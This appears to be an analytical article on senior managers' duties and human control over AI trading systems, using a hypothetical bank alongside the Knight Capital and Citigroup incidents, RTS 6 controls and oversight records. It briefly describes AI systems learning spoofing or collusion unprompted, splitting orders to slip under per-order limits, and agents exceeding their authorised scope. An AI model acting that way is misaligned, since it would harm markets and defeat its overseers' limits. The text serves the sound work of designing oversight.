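A firm could adapt a test described in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, in which researchers forced one pricing program to cut its price and watched whether the other retaliated before returning to high prices. Larkfield could put several copies of its system in a simulated market, briefly force one to trade aggressively and see how the others respond. This would reveal only the first route to collusion, so the developers should also compare the copies' profits with what competitive traders would earn. Even then, copies of Larkfield's own model may behave quite differently from its competitors' models, which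 Larkfield can't obtain.

### Warnings from the Bank of England

Official warnings predate most of this evidence on trading. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech called *Monsters in the deep?* about trading algorithms built on deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern AI. He worried that they might make markets brittle, or learn that turbulence is profitable and amplify a shock. He wanted extensive training and testing, including in simulated markets with several agents, and tight limits on risk. He also thought firms should test whether algorithms followed the regulatory rules, and he expected the trading manager to be responsible for harmful conduct.

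Hall's speech described a possible future and created no duties. The Committee itself addressed the subject in April 2025, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*. It said that AI models might learn to profit from stress and act to make it more likely, and that they might facilitate collusion or other manipulation without the human manager intending or knowing it. FMSB published its spoofing example ten months later. Outside trading, AI agents acted beyond their authorised scope during developers' own tests in 2026.

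A senior manager may have read none of this, but the people who advise heads of trading on AI could be expected to know at least some of it, because it came from the central bank, academic economists and the industry's standards body.

### Whether a manager can still call it unforeseeable

The argument matters only if the firm has broken a rule. Spoofing is market manipulation, and under the UK's civil rules a firm can commit manipulation without intending to. The law on learned collusion is less clear. Competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices, which arguably do not include the behaviour of two programs that have never communicated. A regulator might argue that the programs kept a price at an artificial level, which market abuse law forbids. But traders have long split up their orders and held back to avoid moving the price, so it would be hard to say when such restraint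 became unlawful.

Suppose Larkfield's system learns to spoof in 2027, and the head of trading says nobody could have foreseen it. The regulator would have a strong reply, because the Bank and FMSB had already described manipulation that nobody instructed, and the FCA had told firms to consider conduct risks during testing. The duty takes account of what a manager should have known, and the FCA expects managers to seek expertise they lack. If the head of trading had asked a competent developer what a system rewarded for good prices might learn, the developer could well have mentioned spoofing.

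The regulator also wouldn't need to show that anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of orders. Negligence law offers an analogy, though it doesn't govern the duty of responsibility. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp exploded at an unattended manhole. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A tribunal might similarly decide that a manager should have foreseen that the system could learn to manipulate the market, even if the manager could not have foreseen how.

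The head of trading's answer is that research showing what AI might do is not a warning about this system. Researchers publish thousands of such papers, and the duty does not require a manager to be an academic economist. The simulations produced collusion under particular conditions and are weak evidence about spoofing at a bank. FMSB's spoofing case was hypothetical. If the firm had tested for known forms of manipulation in a reasonable simulated market and found nothing, it would be unfair to use hindsight to infer from the later breach that the tests were inadequate.

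Foreseeability alone can't decide the case, because a manager might foresee spoofing and take sensible precautions, and it could still happen. On the evidence now public, anyone who approves a system that keeps learning in live trading and sets its own order sizes seems to have a weak defence if they say they could not have known it might manipulate the market. Their defence is much stronger if they knew of the risk, tested for it and limited what the system could do, even if the tests missed something.

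A senior manager's defence of not knowing is stronger for a frozen model that only forecasts prices, because it can't experiment with orders. The defence is also stronger for an approval given in 2019 than for one given in 2027, provided nobody extended the 2019 approval without reviewing it. And it is stronger for collusion than for spoofing, because a firm can't test its system against competitors' models and there is no settled way to recognise collusion in live trading.

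The approval papers for Larkfield's system could cover much of this in a page. They would list the forms of manipulation the developers looked for, describe how the simulated traders reacted, and state what the tests could not show. If the system keeps learning in live trading, they should also explain why the firm chose that over training a new version offline, and how much better the results had to be to justify it. A head of trading who can't get a convincing answer to that last question can refuse to approve the system unless its live version is frozen.

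## Limits, kill functions and supervision during trading

Testing will miss some faults, so RTS 6 also requires controls that work while a system trades. Larkfield's head of trading has to decide beforehand which faults the automatic controls will stop and which to leave to the staff monitoring trading.

### What RTS 6 requires during the trading day

RTS 6 is the common name for the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). As it stood in UK law in February 2026, it applied the same live controls to every trading algorithm, whether or not it learns. It leaves firms to set their own limits, so the figures in the Larkfield column are invented.

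| Control | What it does | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Rejects an offer to buy at £5.60 when the share trades at £5 |
| Maximum order value | Blocks unusually valuable orders | Rejects any order above £50,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for an unusual number of shares | Rejects an order for 200,000 shares at 10p, although it is worth only £20,000 |
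| Message limit | Caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations | Allows 300 messages a second |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after it repeats a strategy a set number of times | Stops after 1,000 purchases of one share in an hour |
| Market and credit risk limits | Cap the firm's total exposure | Allow the system to hold £10 million of shares |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff of unexpected trading within five seconds | Reports that orders have reached ten times the normal rate |
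| Post-trade control | Tracks exposure and compares the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers | Finds 60,000 shares where the system's own log shows 40,000 |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all open orders immediately | Withdraws every order the system has in the market |

In the recitals to RTS 6, the European Commission explains that different types of risk need different types of control. Limits on totals can catch a thousand unintended orders that a price collar would miss because each one is sensibly priced. This is why RTS 6 makes firms count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it, without waiting to see whether it trades.

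Limits on totals are especially important for a system that learns. If Larkfield penalised its system for every blocked order, the system might learn to split a £200,000 purchase into five orders of £40,000, each small enough to pass. Only a limit on the total would block the full purchase.

Firms must base their risk limits on factors such as their capital, their strategy, how long they have traded by algorithm and how much they rely on outside vendors. They must also adjust the limits for changes in prices and in liquidity, which is how easily someone can trade without moving the price. Larkfield's head of trading and chief risk officer therefore can't cite a rule to justify a £10 million limit and need their own reasons for it.

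A firm may let a blocked order through, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team has to verify the decision and a designated person has to authorise it. People can't verify and authorise hundreds of orders a second, so at machine speed a blocked order will normally stay blocked.

The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor the trading as it happens, and so must risk staff who do not report to that trader. The firm must also check periodically that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

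The five-second deadline covers signs of disorderly trading. For market manipulation, RTS 6 requires an automated surveillance system that covers every order, but it allows alerts to arrive as late as the start of the next trading day, or the end of that next day if the process is partly manual. If Larkfield's system began spoofing at nine in the morning, it could send about 540,000 more orders that day before anyone had to receive an alert.

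Exchanges add their own protection. The standard for trading venues, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires them to have policies on pre-trade and post-trade controls, on suspending a member's access and on members' kill functions. But each exchange sees only the orders it receives, so if Larkfield trades on four exchanges, only Larkfield can add up its orders across all of them.

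### How much a faulty system can buy before it stops

A simple formula gives a firm's exposure by the time someone stops a faulty system:

**exposure = orders per second × average order value × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)**

Suppose a fault makes Larkfield's system buy 200 times a second, ten times its average rate. Each order is worth £10,000, the prices are normal and the orders are spread over 50 different shares, so they pass all the checks on individual orders and do not trip the throttle. The alert arrives after 5 seconds, the monitor takes 20 seconds to understand it and decide how to respond, and the kill function takes 1 second. At £2 million a second for 26 seconds, Larkfield buys £52 million of shares.

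If the £10 million limit is a hard limit, meaning it blocks further purchases automatically and nobody on the desk can override it, the buying stops after 5 seconds, as the alert arrives. If prices then fall by 1%, Larkfield loses £100,000 instead of £520,000.

This assumes that the system starts with no shares, that every order fills at once and in full, and that all the orders are purchases. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

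| Change | Exposure without the limit | Effect of the £10m limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | £52m | Stops purchases after 5 seconds |
| 2,000 orders a second | £520m | Stops them after half a second |
| The monitor needs five minutes to decide | £612m | Stops them after 5 seconds |
| Only 30% of orders fill | £15.6m | Stops new orders after 5 seconds, with £3m filled and £7m still open |
| 60% of orders buy and 40% sell | £10.4m net, from £52m of trades | Stops trading after 25 seconds if it counts the net position, or 5 if it counts all trades |

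Even if the monitor took 10 seconds to decide instead of 20, Larkfield would still buy £32 million of shares, more than three times the limit. The shares might also fall by more than the assumed 1%, because buying £52 million of them in under half a minute would push their prices up, and they would probably fall back once the buying stopped.

The most important human decision is therefore the choice of limit, which someone can make weeks earlier with time to think. In *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls*, Shen (2021), who has worked with trading and risk teams at several large banks, describes a hypothetical control that uses two lines of code to reject any order above $128 million. He shows how much even this control involves by asking who chose that number, who approved it, where they recorded the reason, who can overwrite it and what happens when a legitimate order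 exceeds it.

He also suggests that a firm should consider lowering a limit if actual trading has reached only 30% of it for several quarters. If Larkfield's system has never held more than £3 million, a £10 million limit leaves room for £7 million of faulty purchases without helping normal trading. The article is an editorial, and he admits that its views may be personal, but a senior manager could put Shen's questions to the trading desk without knowing how to program.

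### Knight Capital: a limit that could not block an order

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to build up positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and described what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to the market. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the installation. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a setting that switched it on. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the old function no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough.

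At about 8.01 that morning, an internal system started emailing staff error messages that mentioned the old function. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not usually read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders. Senior staff almost immediately saw positions piling up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

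The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. By the end, Knight had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. It had bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold across 80 of them, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought across the other 74.

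Knight detected the problem quickly but took most of the 45 minutes to decide what to do and stop the orders. Its long and short positions added up to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, a hard limit of $100 million on the total would have stopped the orders in about 40 seconds. A limit on the net position would have been much less useful, because the purchases and sales nearly cancelled out, to a difference of $350 million.

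Knight had other controls. One kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically at a loss limit, so the firm evidently knew how to build such a control. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data to quote live prices. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

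The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident, and that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight's chief executive should have certified that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but he certified that it had "processes" to comply. The SEC called the certification defective but the mistake unintentional. It brought the action only against the firm and imposed no penalty on him.

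### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one window

The mistaken share order at Citigroup's London trading business in May 2022 passed through many more controls than Knight's orders did. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe it almost minute by minute.

| Time on 2 May 2022 | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 8.48 | The team that monitors in-house orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave | |
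| 8.54 | A trader enters 58 million as the number of units of a share index, instead of the dollar value | $444bn order instead of $58m |
| 8.56 | One window lists 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling; the trader overrides all those that allow it | Hard blocks stop $248bn |
| 8.56 | The trader accepts a second window that shows the remaining total, and the trading system refuses seven orders | $189bn remains |
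| 8.56.40 | An algorithm starts selling; within six seconds, 284 alerts about oversized orders reach the covering desk, which does not escalate them | |
| Until 9.10 | Four automatic controls suspend 242 of the 284 orders | $163bn suspended |
| 9.07 | The trader notices the wrong position on a risk screen | $800m sold short, and rising |
| 9.10.30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the rest | $1.4bn sold in total |
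| 9.31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk | |

Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The trader had checked the size of the order, but a price feed was down, so the field they looked at showed 58 million multiplied by minus one, which was roughly the figure they expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

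The automatic controls stopped most of the order, but Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on an order's total value. According to the FCA, such a limit would have cancelled the entire order. The New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. London had only a soft limit of $100 million, which a trader could override. Because of the broken feed, the soft limit produced a warning that the system could not find the order's total value. A safer design would have blocked any order it couldn't value.

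Other limits were too loose. The hard limit for each share in the order was $2 billion, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days later. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets turbulent, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. If Larkfield has to raise a limit in a crisis, it should give the increase an expiry date.

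The second monitoring team could hardly have understood the problem, because its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The PRA, which had been warning Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018, also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the equities business had changed a maximum order value 985 times without the required approval, so that limit could not reliably protect the firm from their mistakes.

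The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, describes the PRA's case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Both notices penalise only the firm, so they do not establish what reasonable steps required of any individual. A senior manager in such a case would still face obvious questions, such as why nobody had applied New York's limit in London in nine years.

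### What Citigroup's error can tell us about AI

A person made the error and the algorithm only followed instructions, so the case does not show how often AI trading systems go wrong or whether one would have recognised an absurd order. Knight's failure did not involve a learning system either.

The lessons about limits still apply, because a pre-trade control works the same way whether a person or a model created the order. But a soft warning works only if someone reads it, and nobody can when a model sends 200 orders a second. Any limit that matters for an AI trading system therefore has to be a hard limit, which blocks the order automatically.

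The Citigroup and Knight cases also suggest more realistic numbers for Larkfield. Citigroup sold shares at an average of about $1.7 million a second, and its loss was 3.4% of what it sold. Knight's loss was nearly 7% of its combined positions. At those loss rates, Larkfield's £52 million of faulty purchases would cost it between £1.8 million and £3.6 million. Under the hard limit, it would lose about £340,000 to £690,000.

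### Why people are poor monitors of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other information shows that it is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a flight simulation an automated aid that flagged problems. When the aid missed a problem, those participants were more likely to miss it than participants who had to watch the instruments without an aid. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare faults, yet even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

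In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms with research on how people use such systems. He concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Oversight can therefore give a false sense of security. It also lets organisations blame a junior employee for a faulty system that someone more senior chose.

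Green's main examples are officials such as judges, who receive an algorithm's advice on one case at a time, so his evidence doesn't apply directly to a trading desk. But Larkfield's monitor has a harder task, because a judge can spend an hour on a case, while the monitor has seconds to interpret the combined effect of thousands of orders.

Automation bias probably explains only part of what went wrong at Citigroup. The trader relied on a misleading field and clicked through a badly designed window, the covering desk did not normally watch in-house orders, and the second team's software hid most of the alerts. More staff looking at the same screens would have had the same problems. The trader eventually caught the mistake because they expected a position of about $1 billion in one direction and saw $800 million in the other.

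Larkfield could apply this by showing its monitor three numbers together: the system's intended position, its actual position, and the limit. It could also run unannounced drills with invented faults and put the measured reaction time into the formula. If the monitor needs 90 seconds to decide instead of 20, the exposure without a limit is £192 million, and the head of trading can't reasonably treat the monitor as the main protection.

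Green recommends something similar for governments. He wants agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it. He also wants public review of that evidence, which a bank would be unlikely to accept for a secret trading strategy.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

If watching a system isn't enough to control it, we need another account of control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for what a machine did. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the phrase into a philosophical theory with two conditions.

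The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and accept their own responsibility for it.

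Neither condition requires anyone to approve each decision, so the theory suits machine-speed trading better than the idea of a human in the loop. Citigroup's trader typed in the order, dismissed the warnings and confirmed it, yet the software set about selling billions of dollars of shares when the trader wanted to sell $58 million. A hard limit on the total would have made the system respond better to what the trader wanted and left the trader with less to do.

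At Knight, an investigator could trace the orders to the technician who missed a server. But nobody at the firm understood that the old function was still there and could start trading, so identifying the technician would not satisfy the second condition. RTS 6 leaves a similar gap because it requires firms to identify the algorithm and the trader or desk behind each order, but that trader may not know why the algorithm sent it.

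At Larkfield, the tracking condition would require the system to trade less when its managers would have good reason to want less trading. Cutting the position limit to £2 million in unusually turbulent markets would be a crude way to do this. The tracing condition would require the head of trading to be able to explain why £2 million is the right limit and to accept responsibility for it.

The theory is not a legal test, and it doesn't settle whose reasons should count. The trading desk wants profit, the risk officer wants small losses and the regulator wants an orderly market. A system could respond perfectly to the desk's reasons and still manipulate prices. For a senior manager, the theory is mainly useful for checking the claim that a person was "in control" because they had a button to press.

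### The cost of stopping

A kill function doesn't undo completed trades, so using it can leave a firm exposed. Suppose a dealer buys £10 million of shares and starts to hedge them by taking an opposite position that gains if they fall. If someone stops the dealer's system when it has hedged only £6 million, the remaining £4 million is unprotected, and a 2% fall would cost the dealer £80,000.

Stopping can also hurt other traders. When a dealer that normally quotes buy and sell prices withdraws, they are left with fewer offers and worse prices. The damage can be much greater if many firms stop together. US regulators found that many automated traders paused or withdrew as prices fell in the flash crash of May 2010, leaving few buyers. AI systems that learn from similar data might also hit their limits at about the same time.

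RTS 6 accounts for this by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. They must also have a policy on using the kill function and arrangements for managing the positions left behind, and they must test their plans every year. A firm asked ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, whether it needed one button for all its systems. ESMA's answer, *Kill functionality* (2017), concerns the text that the UK later kept. It says a firm can combine switches and procedures, and can withdraw orders gradually to limit disorder, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, immediately.

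Larkfield could therefore stop in stages:

- block new purchases but allow sales that reduce the position;
- cancel all of this system's orders and stop it from sending more;
- cancel the bank's orders from every algorithm and disconnect from the exchanges.

During the first stage, a trader or a simple rule-based program should do the selling, because the system that caused the problem can't be trusted to fix it. In the second stage, the monitor must block new orders as well as cancel open ones, or the faulty system would send 200 more in the next second.

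The monitor also has to know how sure to be of a fault before stopping the system. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs Larkfield £15,000 in missed trades. Without a hard limit, waiting 20 seconds to investigate a real fault adds £40 million of exposure, or £400,000 of losses if prices fall by 1%. On these figures, stopping at once is cheaper if there is even a 4% chance that the fault is real. Most stops at that level of certainty would be unnecessary, so a head of trading who wants staff to act this quickly can't criticise them for every false alarm.

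With the hard limit, the system has already stopped buying when the alert arrives. The monitor can spend the 20 seconds investigating while the position stays the same size, although the £10 million already bought could still lose value. A good limit therefore makes it less likely that someone will panic and withdraw from the market needlessly.

The kill function may not work the first time. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded three and a half minutes after noticing the wrong position. Shen warns that a system that handles five shares in a test may not handle 500 at once, and that a kill switch could fail under that load. Larkfield's message limit could also hold back emergency cancellations if it counts them as ordinary messages.

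Restarting a system deserves more caution than stopping it. RTS 6 requires a designated member of staff to turn a system back on after the throttle has disabled it, but doesn't specify what that person must check first. Larkfield's monitor can stop the system alone, but the bank could require the head of trading and the chief risk officer to agree on the cause before the system trades again. Waiting for them might cost another few thousand pounds in missed trades, but restarting too early could repeat the original fault when the bank already holds £10 million of shares.

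## Evidence that human control was real

Suppose an FCA investigator asks Larkfield in 2030 about orders that the system sent one morning in 2027. By then the head of trading has moved to another bank, the monitor on duty barely remembers the day, and the Sunday job has replaced the model about 150 times. The investigator would have to judge the head of trading largely from what people wrote down in 2027. A careful manager therefore builds up these records before anything goes wrong and, before leaving, gets the bank's agreement to future access to them.

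Ropes & Gray (2026) advise firms to prepare a "supervisory evidence pack" that includes an AI inventory, approvals, minutes, model tests, escalation routes and records of how the firm fixed problems. The pack is a law firm's suggestion, not a regulator's standard. The list is sensible, but a bank could produce every item on it without anyone having influenced the system. A signed approval proves that someone signed it, but the investigator also needs to find out what that person knew and whether they could have refused.

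The FCA has met the same problem at private-markets firms. Akin's *September 2026* (2026), a law firm's round-up of new regulation, describes the FCA's review of conflicts of interest at these firms. All of them had policies on gifts and entertainment, and the FCA wanted to know whether the policies worked in practice. The firms' registers did not always record which conflicts staff had considered, or why staff thought those conflicts had been managed. A register of trading algorithms can likewise omit which risks staff considered and why they thought those risks were under control.

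### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | How it can be hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | The firm knew what it was running and who owned it | It omits retraining jobs, bought components or old code that still works |
| Approval record, with objections | Someone weighed the test results and the case against release | Everyone agreed within minutes, or nobody answered the objections |
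| Reasons for each limit | Someone chose the number for this system | The reason is "same as last year" |
| Change log | Which version was trading at a given moment, and who released it | It lists changes to the code but not to the model's parameters |
| Alert and override log | Staff saw warnings and acted on them | Staff closed hundreds of alerts with the same comment |
| Timed kill-function drills | People could stop the system, and how long they took | Staff knew the date, or the firm kept only the good results |
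| Management information and the decisions it led to | The manager received useful facts and used them | Reports arrive every month and nobody does anything differently |
| Annual self-assessment and validation | Someone outside the trading desk compared the controls with RTS 6 | It repeats last year's answers under a new date |

An investigator can test an inventory in an afternoon by matching 20 orders to their entries, then 20 entries to their algorithms. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that most inventories were complete. Many described each algorithm's intended behaviour and named its owner and approved operators, but some left out the operators. A description of intended behaviour is especially useful for a system that learns, because an investigator can compare it with what the system did. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA also expects governance to continue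 until a firm retires an AI system. The inventory should therefore show when someone removed the old code, a step that Knight Capital had missed.

The most useful part of an approval record is often its account of how an objection was handled. Suppose a risk analyst points out that Larkfield's test data contains no day on which an exchange suspended trading in a share. If the approver writes "noted" and releases the system that afternoon, the record counts against the head of trading, because it proves that someone saw the problem. If the developers spend a week adding 12 such days and repeat the tests, the same objection becomes good evidence of control. An approval without objections is harder to interpret, because the system may have been excellent or the analysts may have learned that objecting is a waste of time. Larkfield could ask one person to argue against each important release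 and record the argument in that person's own words.

A reason for a limit is worth recording if someone could later discover that it no longer holds. "Appropriate for the strategy" is too vague for anyone to find it out of date. A more useful record would be "The desk can sell £2 million of these shares in ten minutes without moving the price by more than 0.5%", because that may stop being true next month and the risk team can check it.

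RTS 6, as the European Commission adopted it, requires records of material changes to the "software" used for algorithmic trading, but doesn't specify whether a model's new parameters count. A firm that read this narrowly could comply and still leave 52 retrained versions a year out of its change log. Larkfield should save every version that trades, along with its training data, and attach the version number to each order. The investigator could then rerun the model that sent a suspicious order.

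RTS 6 also requires a firm's surveillance system to be able to replay orders and trades. A replay shows what the trading system did but not what the person monitoring it saw. Citigroup's trader could see only 18 of 711 warnings without scrolling, so a list of all 711 would make the trader seem better informed than they were. Larkfield could record what its monitoring staff see by saving an image of their screens whenever an important alert appears.

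The times in an alert log can be better evidence of real review than the comments. An analyst who closes 480 alerts in an eight-hour day spends an average of at most one minute on each. The FCA found that at some firms a few people were handling a large volume of market abuse alerts. Some firms randomly selected closed alerts for further review and challenge, which is a simple way to check whether the original review was genuine.

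Mondaq reports that the FCA expects boards to receive regular management information to monitor the outcomes of AI. *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading*, a commentary by Pithia, Deane and Young for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, advises firms to report performance, incidents and control breaches as well as deployments. Even a good report proves only that someone sent it, not that a manager acted on it. At Larkfield, an investigator might find that the cancellation rate rose from 30% to 38% in February, that the March report included the rise, and that the head of trading halved the maximum order size two days later. If no action followed, the report would be evidence that the manager had the facts and did not use them.

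### The annual self-assessment

RTS 6 requires firms to assess their algorithms, governance and controls every year. Under the UK version, amended in October 2025, the risk department writes a validation report with help from people who understand the technology, and tells the compliance department about any deficiencies. The firm's internal audit department, if it has one, then audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix the deficiencies.

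The risk department is independent of the trading desk, but at Larkfield the chief risk officer sets the loss and position limits. If the department reviewed those limits, it would be assessing its own chief's decisions, so internal audit or an outsider needs to examine them. Some firms in the FCA's review had external auditors look at their self-assessments, which often led to recommendations and a list of actions. The FCA thought self-assessments had improved since 2018, although some omitted whole subjects, including outsourced IT and compliance training.

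A template can prevent such omissions. The AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, has one with a row for each article of RTS 6. But a bank could fill in the row on the kill function with just "in place and compliant". A useful entry would give the date of the last drill, the slowest time, the number of open orders and anything that went wrong.

The assessment must include a stress test at twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. The kill function and the other controls must also withstand this load. Yet a faulty system can exceed that level. If Larkfield applied the rule to this system alone, and the system had sent 60 orders in its busiest second, the test would run at 120 orders a second. The faulty system in the earlier exposure example sent 200 a second, so the head of trading could reasonably ask for a test at 400.

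A report from January also doesn't cover the 50 or so versions of the model that follow it. For the rest of the year, the head of trading needs to rely on the rule that triggers fresh approval.

An unresolved deficiency is probably the most dangerous entry in the file. Suppose the January report shows that the kill function fails under heavy load, the developers plan to repair it in October, and a fault occurs in June. The head of trading can't claim ignorance, but would be in a much better position if they had cut the system's message limit from 300 a second to 100 on the day they read the report.

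### Why a clean sample of trades proves little

In machine-speed trading, an auditor who instead picked 300 orders at random and found nothing wrong would have weak evidence that Larkfield had the system under control.

Suppose Larkfield expands the system until it averages 200 orders a second. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, it places 6.12 million orders. If a proportion *p* of them are bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* orders contains no bad ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

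**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large samples**

With 300 orders, *p* is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the sample would contain at least one bad order more than 95% of the time. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that no more than 1% of orders are bad, but 1% of 6.12 million is about 61,000 orders a day.

| Orders reviewed, all clean | Error rate still plausible | Bad orders a day at that rate |
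|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 61,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6,100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 610 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 6 |

At a minute per order, three million reviews would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of one person's working time.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every bad order. If the auditor notices only half, 300 clean reviews are still compatible with an error rate of 2%.

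Faults also tend to come in bursts. At 200 orders a second, 26 seconds of faulty trading produces 5,200 bad orders, which is less than 0.1% of the day's total. A sample of 300 orders would miss all of them more than three-quarters of the time. Spoofing is even harder to find by sampling, because a large order and its cancellation can look normal on their own. The auditor would have to examine what the system was doing on the other side of the market at the time.

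Software can check all 6.12 million orders, and Larkfield should use it, though only for patterns that someone has already thought of.

Sampling is still good for finding common faults. If 5% of orders carry the wrong version number, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include some. An auditor can also take 30 orders and try to trace each to a model version, its approval and the limits in force. If the auditor cannot trace several of them, the firm's records are unreliable.

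Sampling works even better on human decisions, because there are far fewer of them. Larkfield might make 400 approvals, overrides and limit changes in a year, so an auditor who examines 300 has covered three-quarters of them. The auditor should also add the most unusual cases, such as the fastest approvals and the alerts that staff dismissed just before a loss. These cases can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, but they are the most likely to reveal problems.

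### A power to stop the system that nobody has used

An override log with no emergency stops for a year would look the same whether the system had run well or the monitor had become unable to recognise a fault and stop it.

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) examines this problem in European law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires firms to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Bauer argues that the law therefore requires overseers to be able to do these things, and that having a person present is not enough. A regulator can see that a firm appointed and trained someone, but this is a poor guide to whether that person can overrule the system. Bauer adds that overseers' ability to do so decays when the system performs well.

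As evidence of the difficulty, Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Reading a scan is very different from watching a trading system, so the figure is little help in estimating how often Larkfield's monitor would fail. Larkfield has the same problem of proof, although share trading is not among the high-risk uses Bauer lists, such as hiring and credit decisions, and the EU has postponed the duties for those uses until December 2027.

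Most of the paper is a mathematical model of one possible solution, in which a firm that sells AI-assisted work promises to pay if the work fails. If a failure would cost the client £100,000 and the client has an 80% chance of proving the failure, the firm has to promise £125,000 for the payment to cover the client's loss on average.

A court may refuse to enforce a promise to pay more than the actual loss unless the contract protects some further legitimate interest, such as keeping capable people available to step in. In the model, courts recognise that interest only if promises of large payments show clients which firms have such people. The promises can show this only if clients expect courts to enforce them, so either expectation can sustain itself. When clients expect enforcement, they can identify firms with real human backup, which lets courts recognise the interest. When they expect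 only basic compensation, they can't identify those firms, so firms have no reason to maintain backup and courts don't recognise the interest.

Bauer's argument is about what would follow from certain assumptions, and is not evidence of how courts or firms behave. Bauer based the model's numbers on legal sources and earlier work, without estimating them from observed cases, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. Software has verified some of the proofs, but it can't establish that the assumptions are true. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, as the paper discloses. The point that procedure is a poor guide to ability does not depend on the model.

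Larkfield can test the ability more directly with unannounced drills. The risk team should record when the alert appeared, when the monitor decided to act and when the last order was gone. RTS 6 does not allow stress tests to affect live trading, so a drill at full load has to run on a copy of the system. The team should also cancel a few small live orders to confirm that the real kill function is connected. It should run at least one drill while the usual monitor is on holiday, because Citigroup's error came just after the normal monitoring team had handed over to another desk.

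A bank can't prove reliability just by counting successful drills. Under the sampling formula, ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%. The response times recorded and the faults found are more valuable. An investigator who sees ten perfect drills on file might ask whether staff had been told the dates in advance. A March drill that took 95 seconds because the monitor's password had expired, followed by an April drill that took 18 seconds, is better evidence that the bank was looking for problems.

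### Signs that someone was in control

Drills show only what people could do, so the file also needs records of decisions in which they used their power to change what the system did, preferably at some cost to the bank. Examples would include limits that managers tightened, deployments they refused, stops that staff made in time and questions that changed a decision. No regulator has adopted these signs as a test, and managers who knew that an investigator would look for them could stage them.

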